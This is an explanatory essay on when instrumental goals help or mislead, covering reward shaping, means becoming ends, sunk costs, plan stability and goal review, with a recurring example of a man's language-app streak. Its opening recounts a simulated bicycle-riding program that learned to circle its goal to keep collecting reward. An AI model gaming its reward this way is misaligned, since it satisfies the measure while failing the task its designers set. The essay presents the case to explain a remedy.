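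Giving no credit for steps along the way would be safest, but learning is slow when rewards are rare. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The program learned to ride in circles around the goal, because it received credit whenever it came closer and could keep receiving it without ever arriving.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The program earns points for progress and loses the same number when it undoes that progress. Suppose the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses one for each metre it moves away. Riding from 30 metres away to 20 earns 10 points, and riding back out to 30 loses them again. A circle earns nothing, however often the bicycle repeats it, but reaching the goal still earns points.

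The same remedy works in the three-state model. Suppose the agent gets 10 points when it reaches the instrumental goal and loses 10 when it returns to the common state. A full lap then earns 19 + 10 − 10 = 19, as before. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal, it gets the 10 points only once and then loses 1 at every step. Doing laps is the best choice again, and the agent still learns early from the 10 points that it is going the right way.

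Ben's streak works more like the original bicycle. It grows every time he does a lesson, even if he is relearning fifty words he has already forgotten twice. If he counted the words he could still remember at the end of each month, forgetting fifty would cancel out learning fifty. He would also have to keep crediting the conversations themselves, because the remedy adds to the reward for the end and can't replace it.

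### When it helps to want the means for itself

Mill thought it was good that means can become ends, because life would offer very little happiness if people couldn't come to enjoy things that were at first only useful to them.

Friendships often begin this way. Two colleagues share a car to work to save petrol, and after a year they like each other enough to keep meeting after one changes jobs. Neither would gain by going back to caring only about the petrol. Friendship also brings benefits that are hard to get by aiming at them. Someone who visits a friend only to cheer himself up has no reason to visit when the friend is ill and miserable, and if the friend notices this, she will probably trust him less.

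Philosophers call a more general version of this problem the *paradox of hedonism*. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person who thinks too much about getting pleasure tends to get less of it. For example, a woman who joins a choir only to become happier may keep checking whether it's working, which distracts her from the singing. She would probably enjoy it more if she came to care about the music.

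A person can have a reason to acquire a terminal goal, and the goal can still be terminal once she has it. This may seem odd, because a goal she has a further reason for wanting looks instrumental. The philosopher David Schmidtz explains how it is possible in *Choosing Ends* (1994). He describes a *maieutic* end, named after the Greek word for midwifery, as one that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. For example, a young man who wants to find work he can care about may become a nurse and, after a while, care about his patients for their own sake. He had a reason to become someone who cares about them, but he doesn't look after them for that reason.

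Wanting the means for itself also helps people to keep going. Ben's tutor had a net value of 18 when he had a 0.6 chance of keeping up the lessons. If he came to love Spanish and the chance rose to 0.9, the net value would be

0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 12 = 33.

Each hour would probably also be less of a strain, because he would enjoy it rather than have to force himself through it. Allport's craftsman is useful to his customers for a similar reason. They can't see inside the walls of a house, so they are better off with a builder who would be ashamed of bad work even if nobody ever found it.

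### Telling the helpful kind from the harmful kind

The tests for terminal goals can show that Ben now wants the streak for itself, but not whether this is good for him. He can't settle that by asking how well the streak serves his terminal goals, because it has become one of them. The miser does very well by that standard, since he wants money for its own sake. Ben has to ask how the streak affects everything else he cares about.

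The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the harmful kind *value capture*. *Surrogation*, an essay by The Inexact Sciences, explains that people start with rich and subtle values, then meet simplified versions, often numbers, which take over their reasoning and motivation and make their lives worse. A scientist might start out wanting to understand the world and end up wanting citations. Nguyen thinks part of the appeal is clarity, because she can see from a number how well she is doing, which is harder to see with her original aim. But his description includes people's lives getting worse, so the term doesn't help them work out whether it applies to them.

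A useful test is what happens when the means and the old end conflict. A woman takes up running for her health and comes to love it. If she hurts her knee and rests until it heals, loving running has probably made her healthier. If she runs on it every day and damages it, she is giving up her health for something she took up to improve it. She might still say that running matters more to her than her knee, and that could be reasonable if she has thought about it. But Ben never decided that the streak mattered more than the grandmother's story, and he would be embarrassed if Ana asked him about it.

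How good the activity is while it lasts also matters. The runner enjoys most of her runs, so they would be worth something to her even if they did nothing for her health. Ben finds the app dull, and a lesson gives him only relief that he hasn't lost his streak. He is more like the agent that stays at the instrumental goal and loses a point at every step.

He can also ask whether he would mind losing the desire. If he woke up tomorrow without caring about the streak, he would probably be glad to have the extra time. The nurse would be horrified at the thought of no longer caring about his patients. This question can fail with someone like the miser, who may be happy with his love of money, so it's worth asking the people around him too. Mill made a similar point: he thought that the love of money, power or fame often makes a person harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing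 to them.

Ben can test this by leaving his phone in the car next Sunday and seeing how much of the lunch he spends thinking about the phone.

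## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop an instrumental goal

Suppose Ben leaves his phone in the car and spends half of lunch wondering whether he'll get home in time to save his streak. He now knows the streak bothers him, but he still has to decide whether to keep, change or drop it. The same decision comes up with goals people aren't attached to, such as a weekly lesson or a savings target, because the facts that made them sensible can change.

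### A review in five steps

1. Ask whether you still want the end, and whether you already have it. A man who is saving for a deposit can stop if he inherits a house.
2. Ask whether reaching the goal would still help to bring about the end.
3. Estimate what further effort would add, starting from today.
4. Compare that with the best other use of the same time and money.
5. Keep the goal if it comes out ahead. Change it if a different amount, method or measure would serve the end better. Drop it if you no longer want the end, or if no version of the goal is worth its cost.

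*You have to let go sometimes*, an overview of research on giving up goals, lists three situations in which persistence can become fruitless or harmful: the pursuit uses too many resources, the goal is unattainable, or the person no longer wants it as much. An instrumental goal can avoid all three problems and still no longer serve its end, so reviewing the goal includes a separate step to check whether it does.

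An estimate made today can differ a lot from one made at the start. In January, Ben thought that the tutor would raise his chance of a conversation from 0.2 to 0.7, at a cost of 12. Suppose that by April he has had half the lessons. He would now have a 0.5 chance if he stopped, the remaining lessons cost 6, and he is 90% sure of finishing them. Their net value is

0.9 × (0.7 − 0.5) × 100 − 6 = 12.

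If he reused January's contribution of 0.5, he would get 39, because he would be crediting the remaining lessons with what the earlier ones taught him. Subtracting the full cost of 12 would give him 6, because that cost includes lessons he has already had.

Even a goal with a positive net value may not be worth keeping. Steele (1996) explains that the only costs to weigh are those a person can still avoid, and that these are the benefits of the next best option. If a Spanish conversation group meets on the same evening as the tutor and would be worth 15 to Ben after its own costs, he should switch.

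### Why past spending should not count

Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, describes someone who bought a $100 opera ticket two weeks ago and would now prefer to stay at home. She feels she ought to go because she paid for the ticket, though she would stay home without hesitation if she had found it in the street.

Suppose an evening at the opera is worth 30 to her, an evening at home is worth 40, and losing the ticket money costs her 100:

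- Go: 30 − 100 = −70
- Stay: 40 − 100 = −60

The ticket's price lowers both figures by the same amount, so staying at home is still better by 10. Economists call unrecoverable spending a *sunk cost*. If she could sell the ticket, the resale price would count, because she would get that money only by staying at home.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people ignore such costs. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to buy them for Ohio University's theatre, charging $15, $13 or $8 in a random order. They left out six people who bought as couples, since couples would probably decide together whether to go. The other 54 used this many tickets on average:

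| Price paid | Buyers | First five plays | Last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than those with a discount. In the second half, the groups didn't differ significantly.

This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The early differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The $13 buyers also used almost the same number of tickets as the $8 buyers in the first half, and fewer in the second, even though they had sunk more money. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price may have led buyers to expect better plays.

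To avoid that problem, they told 1,806 people online about all the possible prices before selling them entry to a paid counting task. Raising the price by $2 kept people at the task only about 1.1 minutes longer, compared with an average of nearly 14 minutes, and the difference might be due to chance. Earlier field experiments with mosquito nets and water treatment had found no such effect. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence as mixed for mental effort, which is most of what Ben has put into his streak.

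Past spending sways people more clearly when they answer questions about imaginary cases. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski weekend in Michigan and $50 for one in Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. When told that both trips fell on the same weekend, 33 of 61 chose Michigan. In a later version, about a third chose Michigan whether or not they had studied economics, so knowing the rule to ignore past spending didn't seem to help them follow it.

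Past spending may also distort people's estimates of what further effort will achieve. In another of their studies, students imagined running an airline that could spend its last research money on a plane, although a rival already sold a better one. Those whose airline had nearly finished its plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those whose airline hadn't started. Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the money would complete a $10 million plane in the first case and pay for a $1 million plane in the second. Still, Ben could ask a friend who doesn't know how long he has kept his streak to guess what another month of it would do.

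Sunk costs can also make people stop too soon. Heath (1995) let people buy into a bet repeatedly until it paid off. They often stopped once their losses equalled the prize, although their past losses were no reason to refuse the next try. This is the same mistake as continuing because you have already spent too much to stop.

### When persistence makes sense

Doody argues that it can be reasonable to carry on because of what you have already spent. People depend on each other, so they want others to see them as good partners. Someone who keeps abandoning projects looks as if she chooses badly, and finishing them lets her tell a more flattering story about herself. Kanodia (1989) similarly argues that managers may stick with a failing project because dropping it would reveal something about their ability.

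A damaged reputation is a future harm, so it belongs in the review, though Doody accepts that other considerations can outweigh it. It also matters who would suffer the harm. A manager who spends another million of his firm's money to avoid looking foolish may serve his own ends well but the firm's badly.

Someone can also use the time or money she has put into a project as evidence of what she knew when she started. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, give the example of a PhD student deciding whether to stay for another year. He has no record of why he wanted the degree, but he knows that he has given it five years. If he chose sensibly then, he must have had good reasons to give it so much time. Similarly, a developer who finds that she paid 60 to start a project can infer that she expected it to be worth more than 60, even if she has lost her forecasts. If she had paid 10, she could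 infer only that she expected it to be worth more than 10.

They tested this idea with an investment game. When players could see a project's value throughout, they were less likely to finish it if it had been expensive to start. When they had to rely on memory, they were roughly 20–30% more likely to finish the expensive projects than the cheap ones. So people may partly use past costs as a substitute for reasons they have forgotten. A written note works better, because Ben can check a reason he wrote down in January, whereas he can infer from the number 150 only that he once had one.

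A third defence is that honouring sunk costs could help people to resist temptation, which according to Hong (2018) was first suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A woman who expects to feel lazy in February might buy a year's gym membership in January, knowing that she will hate to waste it. This makes sense if she trusts her judgement in January more than her feelings in February. But as Doody notes, people also buy tickets just to have the option of going. If the operagoer meant to decide on the night, her reluctance is the information she was waiting for.

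McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, add that limited money and time can justify continuing. Someone who has spent her savings training as a vet may not be able to afford to train as anything else. Her reason to continue is that she has few alternatives left, which the review already takes into account.

These defences show that "ignore the past" is too crude as advice, since the past affects what other people think, what we know and what we can afford, but not that the spending itself should count. To separate these effects from the spending, Ben can imagine that he had reached today's position without spending anything, with the same skills, savings and reputation, and ask whether he would carry on.

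*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that a past investment isn't sunk if a later choice can still change its significance. For example, a novelist who finishes her book may turn years of failed drafts into steps towards it. If she wants those years to have led to something, she can treat that as one of her ends. But she should remember that another five years of failed drafts would add to the years she wants to have led to something.

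### Why plans should resist reconsideration

If Ben ran the full review every evening, he would have little time left for Spanish. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people plan ahead mainly because thinking takes time they may not have when they have to act, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. If they constantly reconsidered their plans, the plans would be of little use for either purpose.

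Plans also come to depend on each other. Ben has booked leave for the family's two weeks together, Ana has told her parents that he is coming, and his tutor is preparing him for it. If he reconsiders the holiday, he has to reconsider all of that too. Bratman adds that people are more willing to make arrangements with someone who doesn't reconsider them lightly. Someone writing a book also finds early sacrifices easier to make if she trusts herself not to abandon the book at the first excuse.

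It can therefore be reasonable to stick with a plan that you would have changed if you had reconsidered it. In one of Bratman's examples, a man on his way to the theatre learns that he could go to a string quartet concert instead. Suppose the concert would be 3 points better for him than the theatre, but he would lose 5 points by rearranging his evening. He should go to the theatre, even though he would have chosen the concert if he had known about it from the start.

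He can't do this sum every time something changes, because doing it is itself a form of reconsideration. Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habit for when to think again, and that we should judge these habits by how well they work in the long run. He makes two exceptions. People have to reconsider if they learn that the plan is impossible. They should also reconsider if changing the plan would obviously be better, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, unless they have a reason to distrust their own judgement.

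Edward McClennen would allow fewer exceptions. In a puzzle he discusses, a billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you really intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you sick but wouldn't kill you. McClennen thinks you should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and then drink, because people without that policy never get the money. Bratman replies that by the afternoon you either have the money or you don't, and drinking can't change that. Bratman's view seems better suited to everyday goals. Ben's habit of sticking to plans is useful because it usually serves his ends, so he has no reason to follow it when it plainly doesn't.

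His condition about distrusting one's own judgement applies here. Just after a humiliating lesson is a bad time for Ben to decide whether to give up Spanish, even though it may seem obvious to him then that he should.

### How often to check

A brief check of the link costs much less than a full review. Suppose a café owner pays £40 a month for someone to deliver leaflets, and there is a 5% chance each month that he has started throwing them away. If she doesn't notice, she wastes the next month's £40. Phoning a customer on his route takes £1 of her time. On average, the call saves

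0.05 × £40 = £2,

so it pays for itself twice over. It would stop being worthwhile if the chance fell below 1 in 40, or 2.5%. An unreliable check is also worth less. If the call uncovered only half of the problems, it would save £1 and just break even.

She also has to decide how often to call. If the deliveries could stop at any time, they will on average stop halfway between two calls. With monthly calls, she would lose an average of half a month's money, or £20, each time they stopped. At a 5% chance per month, the expected loss is about £1 a month.

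| Calls | Cost of calls per month | Expected waste per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every half month | £2.00 | £0.50 | £2.50 |
| Every month | £1.00 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| Every two months | £0.50 | £2.00 | £2.50 |

Monthly calls are the cheapest. More generally, the best gap between checks is approximately

**√[2 × cost of a check ÷ (monthly chance of a break × monthly cost of a break)]**

With these figures, the best gap between calls is √[2 ÷ (0.05 × 40)] = 1 month. If each call cost £4, it would be two months, so a check that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

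Ben can't measure his own chances this precisely, but he can schedule a check for the first Sunday of each month. Between checks, he should do a full review only if he learns something that affects the end or the link, for example that the family has cancelled the holiday or the tutor is moving away. If a lesson was tiring, he can consider that at the next monthly check.

### What happens to people who give up goals

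People may keep an unattainable goal because they expect to feel worse without it. Wrosch, Scheier and colleagues asked 115 students how easily they let go of goals they could no longer pursue, and how readily they found new ones (*Adaptive Self-Regulation of Unattainable Goals*, 2003). For example, students rated how often the statement "I start working on other new goals" was true.

Students who found it easier to let go of goals reported less stress, fewer intrusive thoughts about their problems and more control over their lives. Students who readily took up new goals reported the same, along with a stronger sense of purpose. Together, the two tendencies accounted for 11% of the variation in stress among students and 23% of the variation in purpose, beyond what gender and race explained. Two other studies, one of 120 younger and older adults and one of 45 parents, some of whom had a child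 with cancer, also linked both tendencies to well-being.

However, the students answered all the questions in a single session, so the study can't show that letting go made anyone feel better. People who are already calm may find it easier to let go, or money and supportive friends may help people both let go and feel better. Haase (2021) found that well-being predicted later increases in people's ability to take up new goals, but not in their ability to give up old ones. This suggests that at least part of the link between well-being and new goals may arise because feeling well helps people find them.

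Later studies haven't settled the question. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* gathers 1,421 results from 235 studies, with searches up to May 2025. It rates the evidence as low to moderate in quality, partly because many studies measured everything at one time and journals may not have published disappointing results. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* even found that people who gave up goals more easily had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities.

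The questionnaire also starts from goals that people have to stop pursuing, so it can't help anyone judge whether a goal is out of reach. The results for taking up new goals do fit the advice to look for an alternative before dropping a goal. Finding one should be easier with an instrumental goal, because the person still has the end and can look for other ways to reach it.

### From symptom to repair

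When a review shows that something is wrong, the symptom can suggest where to look:

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| You keep reaching the goal, but the end gets no closer | False link | Change the goal on purpose for a while and measure the end | Choose a goal whose effect on the end you have seen |
| The goal used to help, but now the number rises and the end stalls or gets worse | Too much pressure | Look at how you are raising the number, then ease off and see whether the end suffers | Do less, add a second measure or check the end directly |
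| You would hate to lose the goal even if you already had the end | Means wanted for itself | Use the substitution test, then ask whether you would be glad to lose the desire | Keep the goal if you enjoy it and it does little harm; otherwise remove whatever keeps the desire going |
| The goal serves its end, but other parts of your life suffer | Harm to other goals | Follow every arrow in the network to the top and estimate the damage | Find a gentler means or limit the goal |
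| You can't say what the goal is for, or the reason no longer applies | Lapsed end | Ask whether you would start today | Stop, and give the time to something you still want |

A goal may have several faults at once. A sound goal that takes months to work can seem not to serve its end, so it helps to decide at the start how long to give it.

Ben's streak shows several of the symptoms. It does little to improve his conversation, he has come to want it for its own sake, and doing lessons under the table harms his closeness to Ana's family. The end hasn't lapsed, because he still wants to talk with Ana's family and can't yet do it well.

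It is June, and the holiday is six weeks away. Suppose another six weeks of the streak would raise his chance of a conversation from 0.60 to 0.61. That gain is worth 1, but subtracting 2 for the time the lessons take and 3 for the distraction at lunch gives the streak a net value of −4. Speaking Spanish with Ana at dinner for the same ten minutes a day might raise his chance to 0.65. That gain is worth 5, and subtracting 2 for the time gives a net value of 3.

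The 150 days don't change this. He will keep the words he has learned, and only the number on the screen will go back to zero. Nobody else cares about his streak, so he has no reputation to protect. The streak may have kept him practising on evenings when he was tired, but Ana can do that too if she expects him to speak Spanish at dinner.

He should therefore change how he uses the app. He can turn off the reminders and open it only to look up words he needed at lunch but didn't know. He could start on a Sunday, when he would otherwise do his lesson under the table.
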